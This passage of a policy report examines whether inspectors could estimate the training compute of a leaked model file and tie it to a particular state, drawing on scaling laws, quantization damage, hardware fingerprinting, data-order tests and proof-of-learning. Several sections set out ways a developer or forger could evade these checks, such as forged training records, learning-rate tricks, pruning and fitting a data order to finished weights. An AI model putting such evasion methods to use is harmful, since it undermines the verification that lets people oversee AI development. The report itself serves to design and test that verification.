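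The constants also depend on the training data and on the text examiners use to measure the loss. Different tokenizers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so examiners would have to convert the loss to a common unit such as loss per byte. Post-training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages while improving it as an assistant. The accused could fit a reliable law by training a series of small models on its own data with its own recipe. Examiners know neither the data nor the recipe, and nobody has shown that they can fit a reliable law without them.

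### Benchmark scores

Examiners could instead estimate compute from how well the model performs. Epoch AI does this for models whose developers disclose very little. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which a typical model would reach the scores of the model in question. To check the curves, it leaves out some scores and tests whether the estimates still look reasonable.

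Within one model family, benchmark scores closely track training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) combined several benchmarks into one measure of ability. The logarithm of compute accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in this measure within each family studied. But families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Suppose scores in one family rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If a model from another family scores 5 points higher than the first family would with the same compute, perhaps only because its developer had cleaner data, an estimate based on the first family would be about three times the compute actually used.

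Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more efficient. Examiners of a secret model wouldn't know which models to choose for the fit.

Post-training causes a larger error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that it can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute would. Benchmark scores that suggest 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit, might therefore come from a pre-training run of 1 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP with good post-training. The reference data can hide this difference because studies of compute and performance often count only pre-training, as *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does. Letting a model write out long reasoning before it answers also raises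 its scores without adding training compute. A forger could raise them even more easily by training the model on the benchmark questions.

Epoch AI attaches 90 per cent ranges to the compute figures in its database. The range is within a factor of 3 for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade and about 31 for the lowest. The best grade generally requires the developer to have reported the main details of the training. If examiners estimated 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the disputed file, the range would start at 9 × 10^23 for the best grade, just under the limit, and at 2.7 × 10^23 for the middle grade. Such a result might justify an inspection, but it can't establish that the run exceeded a fixed limit.

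### Damage from low-bit quantization

The most promising idea on paper uses quantization. Rounding the weights in this way usually makes a model slightly worse, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the damage grows with the amount of training. They took six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, at 20 stages of training each, up to 206 billion tokens. They reduced the usual 16 bits per weight to 4, 3 or 2, and measured how much the loss rose. With P for the number of bits, their results fitted

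rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

One proposed explanation is that the weights move a lot between checkpoints early in training, so a small rounding error does little harm. Later they move very little, and rounding can push them outside the range where they had settled. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) also found that rounding does more harm after longer training, and suggested that a model compresses more information into its weights as it trains on more data.

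Ouyang and colleagues propose using the damage to judge how fully a model has been trained, which is close to what examiners need. For a model with 30 billion parameters quantized to 4 bits, the formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.13 after 3 trillion training tokens, 0.18 at the limit of 5.6 trillion and 0.30 after 15 trillion. The differences between these rises are much easier to measure than the differences in the loss itself.

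However, small errors in the formula become large errors in the token count. If the true rise in loss is 30 per cent higher than the formula predicts, the token estimate will be 65 per cent too high. For a 70-billion-parameter model whose loss rises by 0.2, the formula gives about 10 trillion tokens, while a table in the same paper gives 17 trillion, apparently from a separate fit. It is also unclear which parameters to count in a mixture-of-experts model. Suppose the disputed model has 300 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active, and its loss rises by 0.18. Counting only the active parameters gives 5.6 trillion tokens, which is right at the limit, but counting all of them gives 15 trillion.

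A more basic objection is that quantization damage does not always grow steadily with training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured the damage at hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. One was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of about 11 trillion tokens. The damage rose quickly at first, then stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens. It rose sharply again only when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end.

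They then trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. The damage was about the same each time. They also repeated the experiment from *Scaling Laws for Precision*. With its original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage grew with the number of tokens. With a constant rate and a short final decline, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the 160-million-parameter one. They conclude that the earlier studies had mostly measured the effect of the learning rate.

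The number of tokens may still have some effect, since the damage rose slightly even at a constant learning rate. But examiners probably couldn't isolate that effect without knowing the training schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate reduced the damage, as did averaging several checkpoints. Post-training also changed the damage in SmolLM3, where training on long texts reduced it, a stage that taught general reasoning greatly increased it, and the later stages reduced it again.

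A forger could exploit this by sharply lowering the learning rate at the end of a short training run, which would make the model look heavily trained. A developer could hide a long run by averaging checkpoints, which many do anyway because it improves the model. The test also needs the weights at their original precision. If the file had already been quantized, as the miqu leak had, examiners would have no unquantized version to compare it with.

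### Statistics of the weights

Examiners could also look for signs of heavy training in the weights. Each weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the squares of these amounts make up the matrix's *spectrum*. In a well-trained model, the spectrum usually has a long tail, with a few very large values. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the shape of this tail with one number per matrix. Earlier research had linked this number to how thoroughly a layer is trained.

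Zhang and colleagues collected 499 public models and predicted each model's benchmark scores from those of the three models with the most similar spectra. On a test of general knowledge, where the models scored between 23 and 71, the average error was just under 2 points. This is impressive for a method that never runs the model. But public collections contain many fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, so the method may succeed partly by recognising related models. The study predicts scores and lineage, and does not estimate tokens or FLOP. At best, examiners could use the predicted scores to estimate compute indirectly, with all the errors that benchmark scores bring.

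The closest existing work on reading an amount of data from weights concerns image generators. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, estimated how many pictures someone had used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Fewer pictures led to larger changes in the weights, probably because the model memorised them faster. The researchers fine-tuned models on known numbers of pictures, and then matched the spectrum of each new model's extra weights to the nearest example:

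| Possible numbers of pictures | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 pictures |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.5 pictures |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 pictures |

When the recipe and the starting model are known, weights can contain a measurable trace of the amount of training data. For a disputed language model, examiners would have to train example models with the accused developer's recipe at the same scale, which would break the agreement. The method also estimates the number of different pictures, so it would miss the extra compute a developer uses by training on the same ones again.

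### Models that look costlier or cheaper than they were

A better method lets a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. If the accused has found such a method, examiners who compare its model with older public models will overestimate how much compute it used. The error grows with time unless examiners keep adding recent models to the comparison, and even then they may not know about methods that other developers keep secret.

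Distillation has a similar effect. A small model trained on a large model's answers can perform much better than its own training compute would suggest. But generating those answers also takes compute, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token because it uses only forward passes. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens to train the 30-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, while training the student on it takes only 1.8 × 10^23. If the developer keeps just one answer in ten, the teacher has to generate 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It would be hard to tell from the student's weights whether the developer had used that extra compute or had obtained the same text without it.

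Pruning makes a run look smaller. Suppose a developer trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and then prunes it to 30 billion. Even if examiners knew the right number of tokens, counting the parameters in the file would give them 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would wrongly put the run under the limit. Upcycling makes a run look larger, because the model processed many of its tokens when it was smaller. Merging hides whole runs, since averaging five separately trained versions of a model produces a file no larger than any one of them.

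Examiners might do better to argue for a minimum. If nobody has reached this level of performance at this size with less than a certain amount of compute, the disputed model probably took at least that much. The argument is weakest for the developers with the most to hide, because they may have unpublished methods or a strong teacher model. The minimum also applies to the total compute behind the model, regardless of who supplied it.

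### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to detect this way. A developer has the model write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Most of the compute may go into writing the answers, which doesn't change the weights. If the model in the example writes 10 trillion tokens and its developer trains it on the best 1 trillion, writing takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 1.8 × 10^23. More than three quarters of the compute can then affect the file only through which answers the developer chooses for training.

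The adjustments are usually small. Zhang and colleagues compared three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. For each model, the spectra before and after had a similarity of 0.99 out of 1, and a direct comparison of the weights gave 0.99 or 1.00. This stability helps examiners find a parent model, but scores so close to 1 give them almost no way to tell a short run from a long one.

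In 2024, an estimate could still reasonably leave out compute used after pre-training. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. By March 2026, Cursor attributed about three quarters of the compute behind Composer 2 to its own later training. For a recent model, an estimate that covers only pre-training could miss most of the total.

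### Inherited and added compute

When a developer starts from an existing model, the new model's total training compute includes *inherited* compute, which someone else may have used years earlier, and *added* compute from the new training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed for a new one by up to about a factor of ten. If a rule counts only added compute, a developer can stay under the limit by building on someone else's model. Counting both can make a little fine-tuning look like a huge training run.

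Existing and proposed rules differ on which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because scaling laws describe pre-training and because developers fine-tune the same model many times. *Defending Compute Thresholds* would also count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute.

The European Commission counts cumulative training compute when it decides whether a model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The total includes the compute used to train any weights that the developer reused or merged, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer discarded some of it. It leaves out the compute used for failed experiments, safety testing, training a teacher model for distillation, and generating publicly accessible synthetic data. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes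 on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

Suppose another developer trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens before the agreement took effect, using 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The accused then trained it on 2.2 trillion more, adding 4 × 10^23. If each way of counting applied to a limit of 10^24, the results would be:

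| Way of counting | Compute that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only (Heim and Koessler) | 9 × 10^23 | Below the limit |
| Fine-tuning too, if above 15% (*Defending Compute Thresholds*) | 1.3 × 10^24 | Above the limit |
| Cumulative (European Commission) | 1.3 × 10^24 | Above the limit |
| Further training separately (MIRI draft) | 4 × 10^23 | Above the separate limit of 10^23 |

Under the Commission's one-third rule, the accused would also become the provider of the modified model, because it added 44 per cent of the original compute.

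These rules assume that the developer reports its own compute. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, which is realistic for a company with its own records. If a company that modifies a model can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure, one third of 10^25 FLOP for models in its highest-risk class and one third of 10^23 for others. Examiners with a leaked file would have no company records and no default figure to use.

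The inherited compute is easier to estimate than the added compute. If a lineage test identifies the parent model and its developer has published the number of training tokens, the formula gives the inherited compute. No validated method measures the added compute. The distance between the parent's weights and the file's depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps, and a better benchmark score may come from a little good data or a lot of ordinary data. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to the added compute, and for this model it corresponds to only about 560 billion tokens. To show that the accused had exceeded that limit, the accuser would probably need records of the training itself.

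## Can the file be tied to a particular cluster or state?

Even an exact figure for the training compute would not show where the training took place. No published method appears to identify, from finished weights, the type of chip that trained a model, let alone the cluster or the country. If examiners also have a *training record* (the data order, settings and checkpoints a developer saved during a run), they can test whether the disputed file came from that run. But a record that arrives with the file may be as false as the file's claimed origin, and even a genuine record may not show who ran the training.

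### Traces of the chips

The most visible hint of hardware in a file is its number format. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, note that chips differ in the formats they handle directly. For example, Nvidia's H100 has circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the older A100 has circuits for 4-bit integers. A file of 8-bit floating-point weights might suggest H100s, but anyone can convert a file to another format, so the format shows at most which chips somebody expected to run the model on.

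Chips also differ slightly in their arithmetic. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that GPU types divide up and schedule large calculations differently, partly because their memory caches differ in size. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026), the exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

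In a large model these errors add up and sometimes change an answer. Wimbauer and colleagues asked a small Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38 per cent on one combination of GPU and software and 56 per cent on another. They then tried to identify the combination from text replies alone, testing 30 combinations across three GPU types. When the model always gave its most probable answer, they identified every GPU type correctly with 113 well-chosen prompts. With the most random sampling they tried, accuracy for the GPU type fell to 58 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Zhang and colleagues used output probabilities instead of text. When they had the model's weights, they distinguished GPU types with 83.9 to 100 per cent accuracy, but could not separate two GPUs with very similar designs.

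These methods identify the chip that is running the model, which may not be the chip that trained it. For example, if examiners run the disputed file on their own A100s, the tests will identify A100s. The methods also identify only the type of chip. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), two versions of the A100 gave bit-for-bit identical results, as did two versions of the H100, but the A100 results differed from the H100 results. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that rounding errors can identify a GPU model but not an individual GPU.

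The type of chip used in training affects the finished weights. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training*, the same training on two GPU types can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give very different predictions. But to recognise that effect in a file, examiners would have to know what the other type of chip would have produced, which they could learn only by repeating the training from a complete record.

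The closest work on inferring a training setup from weights alone is *Classifying the classifier* (2020). Its method feeds a short run of consecutive weights to a second network trained on many example networks. This second network could identify the initialisation method and, somewhat less easily, the activation function and training algorithm. The same approach might identify the chip type if someone trained enough example models on each type, but that would be very expensive for large language models. Even then, knowing the chip type would be of limited use, since companies in many countries own the same Nvidia chips.

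### Does the file fit a known data order?

Language models remember recent training text a little better than earlier text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether a model depends on a particular training run. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of older writing survive.) Examiners with a training record would proceed as follows:

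1. Take a random sample of texts from the record and note the position of each in the training order.
2. Compute the logarithm of the probability that the disputed model assigns to each text.
3. Subtract the same figure for an unrelated model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these scores and the positions, which is positive if later texts tend to score higher.

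If the developer shuffled the data at random and the disputed model is independent of the run, the correlation should be close to zero. Its distribution is known, so examiners can calculate a p-value from a formula. The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs large samples. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.16 over 10,000 texts, which is not statistically significant, but about 10^-23 over a million texts.

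Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, whose developers have published their training data in order. The p-value was at most about 10^-8 for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, so hiding the link in those cases meant losing much of the models' quality. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens of training, with a p-value below 10^-10.

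The test can also distinguish models trained on nearly the same text, which is hard to do by comparing their outputs. Two Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained on versions of the same collection, one with duplicates removed, in different random orders. The model trained in the recorded order showed a clear correlation with that order, and the other showed almost none.

The documentation for a smaller Pythia model lists the version of the dataset without duplicates as its training data, but the test pointed to the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60. Researchers had used the model for years to study how training works, and the wrong label was presumably an honest mistake. In a treaty dispute, a similar mistake in a state's declarations could easily look like concealment.

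The p-value is valid only if the developer shuffled the training data randomly. If the developer deliberately put easier texts towards the end, an unrelated model might score those texts higher too. Many developers train in several stages with different data, but the test still works if they shuffle within a stage and examiners use the order for that stage alone. A match doesn't necessarily mean that the file inherited any weights. The null hypothesis is that the file is independent of the whole run, so a model trained on a large amount of the original model's output might also show a weak correlation.

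For a disputed file, the most serious weakness is that the calculation assumes nobody used the file to choose the training order. Someone who already has the weights can compute the scores for any collection of text and then write down an order that fits them, which takes far less compute than training. A strong correlation with a record that first appeared alongside the file is therefore weak evidence, unless something else shows that the order is older than the weights.

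### Replaying a training run

A fuller record lets examiners repeat parts of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this as a way for developers to prove they had trained a model. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples used in each step, and hashes of those examples. The developer encrypts the record for the future verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. In a dispute, the verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed it, and checks whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

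A verifier who replays the training has to allow for some difference from the original weights because of rounding. In tests by Jia and colleagues on a small image classifier, the difference after a single step was about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two separately trained models. After a replay of the whole run, with the same starting weights and data order, it was about 95 per cent. Small errors had accumulated at each step until the weights were almost unrelated to the originals. Verifiers therefore have to check short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint.

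The starting weights also need checking, because a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether the first weights in the record look random. In their experiments, weights failed the test after an average of between one and about seven training steps. A developer who started from an existing model must also supply that model's record. For a disputed file, these linked records would show how much compute went into the earlier model and how much was added later, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

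Few insiders could bring out a complete record of a training run. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 300 billion parameters takes up 600 gigabytes, so a hundred checkpoints would take up 60 terabytes. Replaying the run exactly usually also requires the training algorithm's internal state, which takes up more space. The order of the training data is much easier to carry, since a seed and a list of files may be enough to reconstruct it.

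### Forged records

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was wrong for the original checks. Starting from the finished weights of small image classifiers, the researchers produced false records that passed, with a fraction of the work of training. They exploited the fixed allowance for hardware noise and the verifier's practice of replaying only the largest changes in the weights, which a forger could predict.

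They also found that one earlier forgery method did not work when they tried it, and that a verifier could defeat another by requiring more frequent checkpoints. They found no practical way to use little computation to make a record in which every step was valid, and their own forgeries contained false steps that the checks missed. They concluded that nobody can yet design a provably secure check, because that would require a better theory of how training works, but they considered advance commitments promising.

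*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol designed to resist these forgeries. It aims to establish which data produced a model, even against a cheater willing to use more compute than the honest run took. As in proof-of-learning, the verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints and can replay any segment of the training. The protocol adds two safeguards.

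One check measures what each checkpoint has memorised. Just after a model has trained on some text, it predicts that text noticeably better than similar text it has not seen, and this advantage slowly fades. In a genuine training record, each checkpoint should therefore show the largest advantage on the data that came just before it. The verifier can test this without any training, using about 1 per cent of the data.

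The other safeguard fixes the data order. The developer hashes the entire dataset and combines the hash with a number it chooses to make a seed, which determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, so a cheat can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen moment. The rule would also help with the data-order test, because someone who wanted an order that fitted an existing file would have to try seeds at random, and could not realistically reach a p-value like 10^-60 that way.

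Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens:

| False record | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two different runs joined together | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Checkpoints made by blending two real ones | No fresh memory of the data supposedly just used |
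| Data that the developer claims to have used but skipped | Too many of the listed texts score no better than unseen text |
| Extra data that the record leaves out | A replay of that segment ends at different weights |

The new checks use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, not counting replays. This is little enough to check the whole record, and the results can show which segments to replay. But the protocol misses modest amounts of extra data hidden in a few segments. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fix the order of data that the model has yet to generate, and this gap matters more now than it did in 2023. Choi and colleagues present the protocol as an opening proposal and expect others to look for ways round it.

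### How much noise to allow

Another kind of forgery keeps the real checkpoints but changes the record of the training data. A developer who had trained on forbidden documents could replace them with harmless ones that would have moved the weights in almost the same way. Earlier research suggested that this was easy. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a careful verifier would notice.

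One test measured the ordinary noise from replaying honest training steps and compared it with the errors that forgeries left. When a forger had replaced every example in a step, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise from the honest replays in the two more precise number formats tested. In bfloat16, a less precise format common in training large models, it was still about 100 times as large. But when the forger replaced only one example in a hundred, the error in bfloat16 could be as small as the noise. So a developer probably can't swap its whole dataset unnoticed, but might be able to hide a few documents.

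This makes one type of forgery look much less practical. The original proof-of-learning checks remain vulnerable, because Fang and colleagues used invented checkpoints that did not need to match real ones. Suliman and colleagues also tested only tiny models, with at most 5.7 million parameters.

The right allowance for noise depends on the hardware. In one example, a verifier with an RTX 4090 GPU measures its own noise at 10^-8 and sets the limit there. An honest developer who had trained on a Tesla V100 could show a difference of 10^-6, a hundred times the limit, and fail. Some researchers argue that the limit should be zero, since a replay with the original chips, software and seeds can be exact. Suliman and colleagues consider that unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. It might well be unavailable in a treaty dispute, particularly if the accused uses domestic chips it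 does not export.

The same noise could help identify the hardware. When settings forced a fixed order of operations, replays were exact on the type of GPU that had produced the record and inexact on the other type. Examiners with a complete record could try several types of chip to see which one reproduces the checkpoints exactly. This would work only if the developer had used such settings, which slow training. It would also identify only the type of chip, and a forger could have rented chips of that type. The result would be more informative if only one country uses that type.

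### Records from the accuser

Suppose the anonymous source in the running example also supplies a training record. Examiners could first check for signs of forgery by replaying segments of the run. If they choose the segments at random after receiving the record, a forger can't know which ones need to be genuine. If a tenth of the segments are false, 44 random replays have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. For a run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP with 1,000 segments, these replays would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the examiners would need the coalition's permission for that under the MIRI draft. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the compute needed for the replays but make the record larger.

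If a record passed, examiners could count its tokens and calculate the training compute, instead of guessing whether the model had processed 3 trillion tokens or 15 trillion. They could also see whether the run started from an existing model.

Even a successful replay of the training record would not show who carried out the run. A forger who had really trained the model, such as a company in a third country, would have a perfect record of the run, and it would replay just as well under the accused's name. Cluster names and user names are as easy to edit as file dates, and the calculations would be the same whoever owned the machines.

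An intelligence service could also mislead examiners by stealing a legal, declared model and its data order from the accused, then training the model further. The data-order test would correctly link the resulting model to the accused's legal run but, like a lineage match, would not show who did the extra training.

### What the accused can show

The accused could respond by opening the records of its declared runs. If the disputed file matched one of those runs, it would probably be a leaked or altered copy of a legal model. But the accused would need to have kept the records, and Thakur and Khoury point out that models already in circulation generally lack the records that proof-of-learning needs.

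If the file matched none of the declared runs, the accused state would have shown only that the file came from somewhere else. The state is accused of carrying out a run it did not declare, and genuine records of its declared runs cannot rule that out. The file would be expected to match none of those records whether the state was guilty or innocent.

In principle, the accused could get round this by showing that every chip was busy with declared work the whole time, leaving none free for a secret run. But the accounts would have to leave almost no chip time unexplained. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, using only 0.03 per cent of the chip time that a state with 100,000 H100s has in a year. Repairs, crashes and idle time would normally leave a much larger gap. Even perfect accounts would cover only the chips that inspectors knew about.

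An innocent state therefore can't clear itself completely with its own records. If the rules required it to prove that no secret run existed, anyone with a plausible file could make an accusation it couldn't disprove. The accuser should have to provide evidence that ties the run to a place, and the accused state's records should serve mainly to test specific claims, such as that a named cluster trained the model in a named month.

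### Commitments made in advance

Many of these problems arise because either side can prepare records after the dispute begins. Advance commitments would prevent this. If a developer publishes a hash of its dataset, code and starting weights before training, and of each checkpoint as it appears, it can't later replace them with versions that suit its defence. The timestamps would also date the training more reliably than a knowledge cutoff can. An insider could likewise publish a hash of the data order while a secret run was still under way, and later use it to show that nobody had fitted the order to the finished weights.

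A commitment provides no evidence about runs for which nobody made one. It also doesn't prove where a run took place, because a developer can compute a hash anywhere. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working draft, proposes to address the location problem by installing *network taps* in data centres. These devices would copy the traffic that enters and leaves the AI servers, hash it, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would keep the traffic itself.

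Months later, the verifier could pick some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator would supply it to a sealed facility on its own site, where each side's computers would check that it matched the hashes, repeat the calculations and compare their results. Only a short verdict would leave the facility. Each hash would come from a tap on particular machines, and both sides would log when it arrived, so the system could tie a piece of work to a place and a time, which nothing in a file of weights can do.

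Cankaya thinks builders could use mostly off-the-shelf parts, but the draft is a request for criticism and nobody has built the whole system. The draft doesn't settle what should happen when a check fails, which might mean cheating, a software bug or a flipped bit in a memory chip. If the verifier excused every failure as a malfunction, cheaters would have little to fear, but treating every failure as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree on stages of investigation beforehand.

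Sensors at the site could provide a rougher record. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a classifier that uses physical signals from running hardware to distinguish training from ordinary use of a model. Its dataset includes recordings of 17 models during normal use and several kinds of fine-tuning, as well as training that the researchers had altered to escape detection. Weight updates leave a distinctive pattern in the signals. This could expose training on machines that an operator had declared for serving customers, but only if someone records the signals while the training is running.

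### Proofs that keep the model secret

States might refuse to open their data and checkpoints to foreign inspectors, even in a sealed facility. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such proofs have long seemed far too slow for training, with one estimate that they would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training.

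*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that a different design could reduce the developer's overhead to between 2 and 10 per cent. The developer would prove only a random sample of its calculations. Before training, it would publish a commitment to the model's design, starting weights and data. During training, its computers would publish hashes of intermediate results, while an independent device hashed the traffic between machines. The verifier would then choose steps and individual numbers at random, and the developer would have to prove that those numbers followed from the committed data and weights. If at least 1 per cent of the numbers in a calculation were wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 would miss all of them is about 10^-20.

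The proofs could also include a running total of the FLOP used. A developer could commit to a limit of 10^24 FLOP at the start, and could not then produce a valid proof for any step beyond it. Inspectors could confirm that a declared run had stayed under the limit without learning the model's design.

This system is still a proposal. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest, in their view, is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. This is hard to reconcile with their description of VeriLoRA, which proved single fine-tuning steps, including the backward pass, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. They may mean a proof of the exact arithmetic that GPUs perform, since VeriLoRA uses an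 approximation. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. It would not yet cover a model like the one in the running example, even if the model's developer had cooperated from the start.

Taps, sensors and proofs can only provide records of sites where somebody has installed them. They could help the accused to clear its declared data centres, or they could expose a secret run there. But the source in the example might answer that the run took place in an undeclared building, which inspectors would then have to find. If the building's disks held a series of checkpoints that led, on replay, to the disputed file, and its chips and electricity use fitted a run of that size, the link to the accused would be far stronger than anything in the weights. Inspectors would still need to check that nobody had copied the checkpoints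 there shortly before the inspection.

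## How easily could a third party make a convincing file?

Anyone can download a strong AI model for free and call it a leak, but examiners would probably trace it to its real source within days. A newcomer would have to spend roughly $20 million, mostly on chips and staff, to make a file that no test on the weights could expose. Many governments and companies could afford that, and a developer that already has an unreleased model would not need to spend it.

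### The price of compute

The model in the running example has 30 billion active parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In a well-run training job an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, some 40 per cent of its advertised peak. The run therefore needs about 1.9 million chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in 78 days and two thousand in 39. (The MIRI draft assumes about 10^15 operations per second, which is why its thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in only twelve days.)

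The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks what companies pay to rent these chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average of $2.82 an hour for an H100, so the chips for this run would cost about $5.3 million. At the average for the second half of 2023, $6.62, they would have cost $12.4 million. The same arithmetic gives a price for smaller jobs on a model of this size:

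| Training job | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.82 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on 32 billion tokens | 5.8 × 10^21 | 4,000 | $11,000 |
| Further training up to the MIRI draft's limit | 1.0 × 10^23 | 69,000 | $196,000 |
| From scratch on 600 billion tokens | 1.1 × 10^23 | 75,000 | $212,000 |
| From scratch up to the limit of 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 694,000 | $2.0 million |
| From scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 million | $5.3 million |

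The final run is only part of the cost. The total would be about $21 million if trial runs and failures used as much compute as the final run, twenty people cost $400,000 each for a year, and collecting and cleaning the data cost $2 million. These figures are guesses. An experienced team might spend half as much, while a new one could easily spend twice as much and still produce a poor model.

A real case suggests that the chip estimate is about right. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists DBRX, an open-weight model that Databricks released in March 2024, with 36 billion active parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. That works out to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as the disputed run. At the average early-2024 rent of $5.78 per chip per hour, the chips would have cost $10.4 million. Databricks put the model's cost at about $10 million.

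Finding the chips may be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a rush for rented chips in the spring of 2026 pushed H100 rents up by 40 per cent. The firm's price history lists H100s available without a contract as sold out from February to April. Contracts of three months or more typically require a quarter of the price in advance, so a forger who rents a large cluster leaves the supplier with a record of a customer name and a payment.

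### Four ways to get a file

| Source of the file | Money | Chips and skill | What the forger has to hide | What would probably expose it | Doubt that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled open-weight model | A few thousand dollars | One server and one engineer | Who sent the file | A lineage test against public models | Whether a disguise or an unreleased parent escaped the test |
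| Open-weight model trained further | About $10,000 to several hundred thousand | Up to 100 chips for a month, and a small team | A modest chip rental | A lineage test, if the story is of a model trained from scratch | Who did the further training, and how much |
| Model trained from scratch | About $20 million | 1,000 to 2,000 chips for one to three months, and an experienced team | A large cluster and everyone who worked on it | Evidence from the place where the forger trained it | Who ran the training |
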